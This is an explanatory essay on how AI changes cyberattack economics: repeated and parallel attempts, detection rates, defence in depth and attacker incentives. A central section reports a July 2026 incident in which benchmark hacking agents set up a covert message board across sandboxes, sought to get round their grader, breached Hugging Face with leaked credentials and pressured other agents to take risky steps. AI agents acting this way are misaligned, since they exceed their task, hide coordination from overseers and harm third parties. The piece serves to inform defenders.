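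The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI and Cybersecurity*, an early draft, draws on a panel of security experts. One panelist describes how ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' files and demand payment, rush to use a cheap new exploit. Within a couple of weeks they run out of vulnerable victims, and attacks subside until the next exploit appears. Cheap retries are often of less use in intelligence operations because, as another panelist points out, these often have only a short window of opportunity, and failure can expose valuable sources and techniques.

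The attacker can move to another organisation that hasn't seen the technique, but this stops working if organisations share what they learn. An email provider with thousands of customers can use a warning from one to protect the rest.

Fear of retaliation also limits some attackers. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, and governments worry about inviting attacks on their own vulnerable systems. AI doesn't make prosecution or sanctions any less severe, but it might give serious capabilities to attackers who care less about the consequences.

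The Golden Gate Institute for AI calls the steps that hold an attack back "rate-limiting". Even a simple phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, involves finding targets, writing messages, using the stolen passwords and laundering the money. If AI writes the messages for free, the attacker may still run out of good targets or people who can launder the proceeds. According to one panelist, state-backed attackers usually have the technical ability to carry out an operation but lack the intelligence they need for it.

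So the institute expects AI to matter most where it removes these bottlenecks, or where it improves the quality of attacks more than their quantity. One reason is that, under the detection formula, each extra attempt adds another chance of detection, whereas raising p or lowering d improves the attacker's odds without more attempts.

Defences that work mainly by wasting an attacker's time can still become less effective when each attempt takes little effort. Carlini and colleagues describe exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in hours and that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic concludes that security measures that make an attack tedious may protect much less than before, while those that impose a hard barrier remain valuable.

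### Knowing when an attempt has worked

An attacker who keeps trying until something works needs a success signal, which is feedback that shows whether an attempt, or a step of it, has worked. Huang's calculation assumes such a signal, because a checker has to judge each attempt before the next begins.

An attacker can often tell from the target's response whether an attempt worked, as when someone tries a stolen password. A website that uses a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, has to let a visitor through after a correct answer. This makes the cost of such an attack easy to estimate. *COGNITION* (2025) uses the cost per call and the expected number of attempts to estimate it for AI models that solve CAPTCHAs. The estimate holds only if the success rate is fixed, so the paper separately tests attackers who learn from feedback.

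The signal can vary a lot within one field, as the search for software flaws shows. An automatic tool can confirm errors in how a program handles memory. When Carlini and colleagues used such a tool to check an earlier model's findings in the Firefox browser, all 112 bugs they reported were genuine. Logic flaws are harder to confirm, and Anthropic had no comparably reliable check for them. For example, if a login page lets in someone it shouldn't, the program may do nothing that an automatic tool would recognise as an error.

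An unreliable signal of success can ruin a strategy of many attempts. Suppose an attacker always recognises a real success but also mistakes a fraction f of failures for successes. The chance that the first apparent success is real is p/(p + f − pf), the same formula as before with f in place of d. At p = 1% and f = 5%, it is only 17%. This hardly matters if the attacker can test a supposed password and discard it, but it matters much more if they act on the result irreversibly.

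When no automatic test exists, people can check the results, but their time soon costs more than the computing. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, allows 20 seconds of human inspection per image at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents. If 1% of images were good enough, inspection alone would cost $28 per success, and cheaper AI would not reduce that cost.

For other goals, the attacker learns the result late or never. Someone who spreads political propaganda may never learn whether it changed any votes, and a spy may need months to find out whether a stolen document is genuine. An attacker can avoid the wait by making many attempts before any results come in, but some will turn out to be unnecessary. At p = 10%, an attacker who can stop at the first success needs ten attempts on average, while one who must choose the number in advance needs 44 for a 99% chance of success. The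 extra attempts also make detection more likely. If d = 5%, the defender has a 31% chance of catching the first attacker before they succeed, and an 87% chance of detecting at least one of the second attacker's failures.

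## What do many parallel copies add to repeated attempts?

Running copies in parallel saves an attacker time, but how much the extra attempts help depends on how similar the copies are and whether they share what they find.

### More tries before anyone reacts

The earlier 17% chance of success, at p = 1% and d = 5%, applies when the attacker makes one attempt at a time and the defender can respond before the next one starts. Suppose instead that each attempt takes an hour, the defender needs at least an hour to respond, and 100 copies start together. The chance of at least one success rises to 63%. The defender has a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one failure, but can't respond until all 100 attempts have finished.

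Against many copies, the defender's response time can therefore matter more than the detection rate. A defender who takes a day to react gives 100 copies time to make 2,400 such attempts. Automatically blocking suspicious activity within seconds removes most of the copies' advantage, especially if they all use the same account and a single ban stops them.

### Copies tend to fail together

The 63% also assumes the attempts are independent. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so if one copy lacks a skill, they all do. Runs still differ because the model generates text with some randomness, but they probably differ less than the attempts of a hundred people would.

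Most measurements compare different models, which are presumably less alike than copies of one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that better models won't necessarily bring more variety. The paper also cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

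Shared errors do less harm to an attacker than to someone who takes a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An attacker with a reliable success signal could try each answer until one worked. (Some of the 98.4% may be lucky guesses, which multiple-choice questions make easy.)

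Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team of N is really worth. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the effective number is

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ stays constant as the team grows, this never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.2 no number of copies is worth more than five. In their experiments, 30 copies of a small model that debated hard multiple-choice questions produced barely more variety than one. On mathematical word problems, 30 copies were worth about six when they received no useful information from one another, but only about 1.8 when they read one another's answers. Although communication can spread a discovery, it can also make the copies more alike.

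Mixing different models was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna tried that got past the ceiling. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two agents with different set-ups could match or beat 16 identical ones. However, both studies relied mainly on small models and on tasks where the team has to settle on one answer.

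An attacker who needs only one success can benefit more from similar copies than the effective number suggests. In the earlier example where success rates follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, attempts on the same target have a correlation of 1/11. By the formula, 100 attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones, which at 1% each would have a 10% chance of at least one success. The actual chance is 22%, which would take about 24 independent attempts. The effective number measures how much copies add to an average, so it can't replace N in 1 − (1 − p)^N.

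### Starting from one another's discoveries

Sharing discoveries can matter much more than variety. Suppose an attack must get past five barriers in a row, and each try at a barrier has a 1% chance of success. An isolated run that must pass all five without a failure has a 0.01^5 chance, or one in ten billion. If copies keep each breakthrough and pass it on, each barrier takes 100 tries on average, and all five take about 500.

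Most of that saving comes from keeping progress, which a single agent could also do. Parallel copies speed up the work, and how much depends on whether they share their progress. In the table, a round is the time one try takes.

| Arrangement | Rounds until an agent has passed all five barriers | Total tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies that start over after every failure | about 100 million | about 10 billion |
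| One agent that keeps its progress | 500 | 500 |
| 100 copies that each keep only their own progress | about 120 | about 12,000 |
| 100 copies that share all progress | about 8 | about 800 |

Without sharing, the attacker has to wait for one copy to get lucky five times. With sharing, a different copy can get lucky at each barrier. (The total with sharing is about 800 rather than 500 because all 100 copies try in every round, even though one success is enough.)

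The example assumes that a breakthrough works for every copy and stays available. A stolen password meets both conditions until somebody changes it. The example also assumes that the copies can tell a real breakthrough from a false one, since a mistake that spreads to all of them can waste all their effort. If no copy can get past one of the barriers, sharing only helps them all reach that barrier sooner.

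### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shared discoveries in this way, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability.

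In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of individual agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated computing environment, or sandbox. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

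Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task.

The sandboxes all got their software packages from the same internal service, where agents noticed traces of one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for help with an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

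Within hours, the agents made their first big discovery, which was how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a grader would reject any string obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the string. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected, and some warned newcomers not to look at the string. The copies were similar and had apparently made the same mistake, which the board helped to spread.

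This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, which they hoped held clues about the grader. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and it posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to return internal data. A second agent reproduced the technique and posted its version, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers.

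Few of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack had to discover the first way in, because the rest could start from the latest discovery on the board, like the copies that share progress in the five-barrier example. OpenAI describes agents in separate test runs using credentials that others had recovered and reading results that others had collected. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

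Sharing also let work continue after the agent that started it had stopped. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of them passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of nine back to this new agent.

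### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Some experiments could produce information only after the agent that ran them had submitted its answer and stopped, so only other agents could use the result. Other experiments were likely to stop the agent that ran them from finishing its own task.

A group might want such experiments even if they hurt the agent that runs them. Suppose an experiment lowers one agent's chance of passing its task by 20 percentage points, but the result raises the chances of 700 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The group loses 0.2 expected passes and gains 0.7. An agent working alone would lose the 20 percentage points and gain nothing.

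The agents could accept this without caring much about the group. Many had seen the forbidden string and believed the grader would fail them anyway. Coordinators also looked for volunteers with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One told a hesitant volunteer that it had nothing to lose and that the information "saves hundreds". But some agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. Other companies' models might behave differently.

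One volunteer tried to force a reset of its own sandbox and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. All the copies could therefore learn from a failure that ruined only one copy's run. But the agents were not always willing to take such risks. The agent that had first proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the experiment was more likely to ruin its task than to help.

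How much the board improved on separate agents is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader, and some of the coordination may have distracted them. They overwrote one another's work, and one announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

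### How the volume of activity exposed the agents

So much activity was hard to hide. On 27 June, before the main message board existed, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and learned that agents were using the package service to leave messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

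The traffic became so heavy that the service crashed late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, replaced it with a fresh copy and restricted what agents could do with it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again in a new way.

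People saw and investigated both alerts, but neither alert stopped the agents for long, so neither would count towards the detection rate d. OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the communication between agents at the time, and that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The early signs may also have looked less alarming because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

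Hugging Face noticed the intrusion separately. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort real warnings from everyday noise in its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, about two days after they first got in. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

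By then, much of the attack had stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents ended at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as its main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, but they don't know why. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, one day after another alert and four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

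The agents also left a great deal of evidence. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day, with 7,677 actions on 11 July alone. Most of the actions failed and led nowhere, according to Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents reached private credentials and source code, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the hacking tests.

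More evidence helps defenders only if they can analyse it. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. In the passage Forlini quotes, Hugging Face includes the growing amount of evidence among the problems that AI agents create for defenders, along with the number of paths the agents can test and how quickly they replace failed ones.

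One event can't establish a general success rate. Nobody has repeated it with the same agents and no message board, so it is unclear how much sharing contributed to the outcome. The agents also ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Criminals running an open-weight model on their own machines would not face those restrictions, but they would have to supply the computing power for thousands of agents.

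The account of the agents' reasoning is also less certain than the counts suggest. Wijk and colleagues had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They used AI agents to do much of the reading, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice those agents' errors.

### What limits the number of copies

Each copy adds computing costs. A full run of AISI's simulated attack cost roughly $85 with one of Anthropic's models, so 10,000 runs would cost about $850,000. The same number of runs would cost about $12,000 with the cheapest model that AISI priced, but that model also made the least progress. Reading the records is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days of analysis.

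Money may not be enough if the attacker wants to run all the copies at once. A company that sells access to a model can cap each customer's usage per minute. OpenAI raised the investigators' cap from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million so they could get through the records in time. An attacker who wanted that much would be conspicuous, and one who used an open-weight model instead would need enough chips to run every copy.

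Adding copies also saves less and less time. In the five-barrier example, going from 100 copies to 1,000 cuts the time from about eight rounds to five, but raises the number of tries from about 800 to 5,000. Even a million copies would need five rounds, because no copy can start on a barrier until one has passed the barrier before it.

Dividing up the work reduces this waste, but coordination also takes effort. The main coordinator on the message board complained of "too many duplicate efforts" even while it was assigning tasks to prevent them. The board also became harder to read as it grew. The list of top-level messages reached 14 megabytes, and agents began setting up separate mailboxes to avoid searching it for replies.

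## Does the defender have to stop every attempt?

People usually express the fifth condition, that one success is enough, with the slogan that an attacker has to succeed only once, but a defender has to stop every attempt. A well-known version dates from October 1984, when the IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying, killing five people but leaving her unhurt. The IRA warned her government in a statement that "we only have to be lucky once, you have to be lucky always", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated 'Real IRA' needs to 'get lucky' only once*.

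But the bombers also had to avoid arrest. One of them, Patrick Magee, had left a palm print on the hotel's registration card, and the police identified him from it. In June 1985 they followed another IRA member to a meeting with him and arrested both, along with three others. The group was planning to set off sixteen bombs within two weeks, and the police found and disabled one that was already in place.

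### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma

Computer security experts call the slogan's idea the defender's dilemma. *Writing Secure Code* (2002), a Microsoft Press book for programmers, breaks it into four principles. The defender must protect every point, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can prepare only for known attacks, but the attacker can look for unknown flaws. The defender must also be on guard all the time, because the attacker picks the moment, and must follow rules that the attacker can break.

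Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, made the opposite argument. An intruder leaves many possible signs of their presence, and the defender has to notice only one to start responding. As the intruder spreads to more machines, someone is more likely to notice.

Both versions can be true at once. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of exposing the intruder. A single intruder has a 12% chance of finishing undetected. If ten intruders try independently, there is a 73% chance that at least one does. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this structure "OR-of-ANDs" because a breach needs only one successful path, but the attacker has to complete every step on it.

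The slogan fits best when the first success does the damage immediately, as a bomb does. A spy who has broken into one laptop but wants files from a company server still has a lot to do, which gives the defender time. But the defender has to be able to see the spy's activity, and Bejtlich concedes that this is often outside the security team's control because the team doesn't own the computers. Someone also has to act on what they see. OpenAI's staff investigated two alerts before the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents carried on.

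In the personal blog post *AI Attack Slop*, Herring applies the inverted slogan to attacks by AI and reports 115 incidents without a successful breach. This is weak evidence, because 17 of the incidents were still open and the list would not include a breach that nobody had noticed. Even if the other 98 were a fair sample of independent attempts, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to 3%.

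### Why attackers leave most weak targets alone

The slogan assumes that a defence is only as good as its weakest part, which economists treat as one of several possibilities. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasts the usual assumption, that a community benefits from the sum of everyone's contributions, with cases where only the smallest or largest contribution counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same three rules to the reliability of computer systems. If each family in a town builds one stretch of its wall, the town is only as safe as the lowest stretch (weakest link), but if each family builds a complete wall, one inside another, the town is as safe as the best wall (best shot).

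Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why the weakest-link rule predicts so badly what happens to ordinary internet users. About 20% of them choose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet criminals don't rob anything like 20% of users. Their explanation is that a criminal who wants money from anybody attacks a crowd, and a method of attack is worth using only if it pays on average across the crowd. In symbols, it pays if

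(1 − b) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + …) > C,

where pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, b is the chance that a bank or other provider blocks the fraud, and C is the cost of attacking everyone.

The users' efforts therefore add up. When most people take a precaution, the attack stops being profitable, and the few who didn't take it are spared too, because the attacker can't tell in advance who they are. Suppose finding out the name of somebody's dog costs $1, and one name in 10,000 gets the attacker into a bank account. Each account then costs the attacker $10,000, which is probably more than most accounts are worth. Even the easiest victims may bring in little, since several criminals are likely to find them and have to share the proceeds. The bank's fraud checks then act as a best-shot defence, because the criminal gets nothing if any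 one check catches the transfer.

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million attackers 1,000 to one, so most users can't have a persistent attacker of their own. Attackers who research victims individually also need to know whom to research. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and an attacker needs one success in 20 to make money, they must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else.

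Herley adds that the slogan becomes true again if attacks cost nothing or the possible gain is unlimited, because the profit calculation then no longer deters anyone. The calculation also doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than money. Someone who is after one particular person will look for that person's weakest point, and Florêncio and Herley leave such attackers out of their model. So being one of many potential targets gives a ministry or a power station little protection from a foreign government.

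AI could also reduce the protection that ordinary users get from being part of a crowd. If an agent can find a dog's name for one cent, the account that cost the attacker $10,000 in the example costs $100. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about software. An attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to find than one in a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly ignored small programs. If AI cuts the cost of finding flaws, many small programs become worth attacking. AI's errors matter little here, because if 10% of the exploits fail, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

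Carlini, Nasr and colleagues also worked out the cost of a later step, searching stolen data for something to sell. A language model found over 600 passwords in half a million emails from the company Enron, about twice as many as a conventional tool, but it cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. They estimated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Such searches will be profitable more often as models get cheaper.

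The later steps can still hold criminals back, though. Herley points out that bank transfers are usually reversible, so thieves need "money mules", people who pass the money on in a form that banks can't recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and AI does not obviously make mules easier to recruit. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by an analyst who spent over a decade studying criminals' systems, adds that criminals have bombarded the internet with automated attempts for decades. The analyst therefore asks where AI could improve on this existing automation.

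### Layers against independent attempts

Attackers might succeed more often if they varied their attempts. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that worms and botnets make enormous numbers of attempts but usually repeat the same technique, so defences that stop one attempt typically stop them all. Lohn asks what would happen if AI made each attempt different.

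The model starts from defence in depth, in which an attack has to get past several defences in a row. Let f be the chance that a layer fails to stop an attempt, and m the number of layers. If the layers fail independently, one attempt gets past all of them with probability f^m. With N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − f^m)^N.

This is the usual formula for repeated attempts, with p = f^m. When the risk is small, it is close to N·f^m, so each extra layer multiplies it by f. The increase in attempts that a defender can offset grows exponentially with the number of layers added. If each layer fails 43% of the time, three extra layers more than offset ten times as many attempts.

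With ten such layers, the risk that any of five attempts succeeds is 0.1%. Ten layers would almost certainly fail against a million attempts, but twenty would keep the risk to about 5%. Keeping the risk to 0.1% against a trillion attempts would take 41 layers. Each of these layers is weak, failing nearly half the time. Better layers would reduce the risk further. Extra layers cost money, and Lohn notes that they may also slow down work and annoy users.

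Lohn treats all layers as equally strong, which is the worst case for the defender at a given average failure rate. For example, if one of two layers always fails and the other never does, the average failure rate is 50%, but nothing gets through.

In a second version of the model, each layer only delays the attacker, and the defender may detect them in the meantime. If the defender detects attackers at a rate λ and each layer takes a time τ to get past, an attacker passes all m layers undetected with probability e^(−λτm). Making both sides ten times faster leaves this probability unchanged, although the attacker can then fit in more attempts. Making only the attacker faster raises it sharply. With 20 layers and λτ = 1, halving τ makes each attempt about 22,000 times more likely to succeed, and the defender then needs 40 layers to restore the original probability.

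Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack, because software already scans networks, phishing depends on how soon people open their messages, and connection speed limits how fast files can be copied. Defenders can also deliberately slow attacks down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or locking an account after several wrong passwords.

### When the layers share a weakness

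The calculation depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose that each attempt also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way past all twenty layers at once, such as an administrator's password that switches them all off. A million attempts would find it ten times on average, and the chance of at least one breach would rise from about 5% to over 99.99%. Adding more layers wouldn't help if the same password switched them off too. With this flaw, the twenty layers protect the target less well than fourteen independent ones would.

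Layers can also fail together because some attackers are better than others. Suppose half of the million attempts come from skilled attackers, who get past each layer 63% of the time, and half from clumsy ones, who do so 23% of the time. The average is still 43%, but the skilled attackers would get past all twenty layers about 49 times. The defender therefore needs to know how the layers perform against both the best attackers and the average one.

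Some targets have few layers of defense. Lohn gives the example of a web service open to the internet, where an attack may have to get past only a firewall and a check on user input.

### Attackers who learn

The calculations that multiply f by itself assume that an attacker starts over after every failure, but a learning attacker keeps what each attempt revealed. In Lohn's most extreme case, every layer stops the attacker once and never again. More generally, if a layer stays broken once the attacker has beaten it, the attacker fails an average of (1 − f)/f times per layer, or m(1 − f)/f times across all m layers. With twenty layers and f = 43%, an attacker who always starts over needs an average of about 21 million attempts to get through, while a learning attacker gets through after an average of about 27 failures.

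Layers only delay this attacker, so the defender has to use the delay to catch them. Lohn assumes that each failed attempt has a probability d of being detected, and that defenders then remove the attacker and repair every layer the attacker had broken. In Lohn's example, there are 15 layers, each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer (f), d is also 5%, and 100,000 attackers work separately. On average, an attacker fails 19 times per layer, or 285 times in total. The chance that 285 failures all go undetected is 0.95^285, about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is less than 5%.

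This calculation assumes every attacker has average luck, which understates the danger. An attacker who succeeds after only 100 failures has a 0.6% chance of having gone undetected, about 13,000 times the chance for one who fails 285 times first. Among 100,000 attackers, those who succeed early account for most of the risk.

The following recalculation is this reference's own and does not appear in Lohn's paper. It averages over all the numbers of failures that an attacker might need. The earlier detection formula for a single attacker applies to each layer in turn, with f in place of p. If u = 1 − d is the chance that a failure goes unseen, an attacker gets past all m layers with probability

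(f/(1 − (1 − f)u))^m.

With Lohn's numbers, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting past one layer and about a one in 22,000 chance of getting past all fifteen. Among 100,000 attackers, an average of 4.5 would get through, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

| Defence against 100,000 learning attackers | Chance of a breach, using the average number of failures | Chance of a breach, averaging over luck |
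|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, f = 5%, d = 5% | 4% | 99% |
| 22 layers | 0.005% | 4% |
| 30 layers | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| 15 layers, detection rate doubled to 10% | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |
| 15 layers, f halved to 2.5% | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |

(Each row changes only what it names.)

Each extra layer still cuts an attacker's chance by a constant factor, so the benefit of adding layers is still exponential. But the factor is about 2, not the 2.7 that Lohn's method gives, so the defender needs 22 layers to get the protection Lohn expects from 15. Lohn also finds that doubling the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer or the detection rate brings roughly the same very large improvement. After averaging over luck, all three still help a great deal, but doubling the number of layers helps most.

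Lohn had sounded less hopeful a few months earlier. According to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), an op-ed by Lohn described how defence in depth breaks down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. The recalculated figure for 15 layers fits that warning better than the paper's own figure does, although better defences would still change the outcome.

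In the model, attackers also don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. Criminal gangs may well behave this way, but copies of one AI under one person's control have less reason to, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries freely. Suppose the 100,000 attackers share all their progress, and the defender removes each one it catches but leaves the broken layers as they are. The group would fail about 285 times in total and lose about 14 members before getting in. If the defender instead repaired every broken layer after each detection, sharing wouldn't help the attackers, because each detection would send the whole group back to the beginning.

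Repairs could also make the real risk lower than 99%. In Lohn's model, fixing a flaw that one attacker used doesn't stop the others, but in practice a new password or a software patch often stops everyone who was relying on the same weakness.

### What defenders gain from AI

AI can improve the defence at several points. In an interview with Google Cloud, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that it could help defenders at each of the seven steps in a common model of how attacks unfold, though attackers would still sometimes win. For example, if AI checks suspicious events cheaply, defenders can make their alarms more sensitive and detect a larger share of attacks without overwhelming staff with false alarms.

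Defenders can also make many attempts in parallel with little effort. A software company can have a thousand agents search its own code for flaws before releasing it. The company has the full source code, and a failed search doesn't alert an enemy or lead to an arrest. When a search succeeds, one repair can protect every customer who installs it.

The same tools help attackers search, so the question is how the balance changes when both sides search more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 finding that, in cybersecurity, extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

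For example, suppose a program has ten flaws, and each search by either side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. Both sides make the same number of independent searches, and the attacker gets in by finding a flaw the defender has not repaired.

| Searches by each side | Chance the attacker gets in if the defender repairs every flaw it finds in time | Chance if each repair is in place only 80% of the time |
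|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 93% | 98% |
| 500 | 6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 89% |

At first, the attacker discovers more and more flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, and the attacker's discoveries become useless. In the last column they stay useful, because the attacker can keep using flaws that the defender knows about but has not yet fixed. In the middle column, the defender wins only because no new flaws are added, whereas a company that keeps adding code also keeps adding flaws.

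The pattern doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. Software may favour the defender more than most, because defenders can fix it once they know what is wrong. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers who know about them are prompted to fix them. An army would gain much less by publishing a map of its minefields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the overall effect of AI as an open question, since attackers may also be able to use the tools that help defenders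 find flaws.

Many useful defences don't depend on the AI model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should put its main defences against misuse outside the model. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, it has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing. But the recipient's email provider can scan the message, and the browser can warn about the link. These defences also work against people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. They add layers of protection, although an attacker can test messages against some of them in advance.

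### Slow repairs and old systems

All of this helps only defenders who use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to companies because doing so assumes that companies will invest in their defence. If attackers invest and a company does not, the attackers gain the advantage, however good the available defences are.

Even organisations that do invest can be slow. The Cloud Security Alliance says that many networks rely on outdated hardware, and that in organisations with complex networks, even changing a firewall rule can take weeks or months. Attackers can be much quicker. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, describes a flaw in the product Ivanti Sentry that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing code that showed how. Attackers exploited another flaw, in the AI software LiteLLM, within 36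 hours. These two striking cases do not establish the usual delay or show that the attackers used AI.

Publishing a patch can help attackers for a while, because they may find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If AI makes that comparison faster, customers have less time to install the patch before attackers can use the flaw. A hospital that can't switch off its equipment for an update remains exposed, even if the manufacturer has done everything right.

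Defenders may also adopt AI more slowly than attackers. Kara Sprague, the head of the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew that attackers had gained the advantage in 2025, largely because they did not face obstacles such as corporate governance. A criminal can try a new agent the day it comes out, but a bank first has to consider whether the agent might block a legitimate payment or shut down the wrong server.

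Old machines that nobody can repair depend on the layers of defence around them. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to divide their networks into smaller parts and to put defences in series, so that an attacker has to get through one after another. If the defences are in parallel, each guarding a different entrance, the attacker has to get through only one and can choose the weakest.

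## What does the evidence on AI hacking show?

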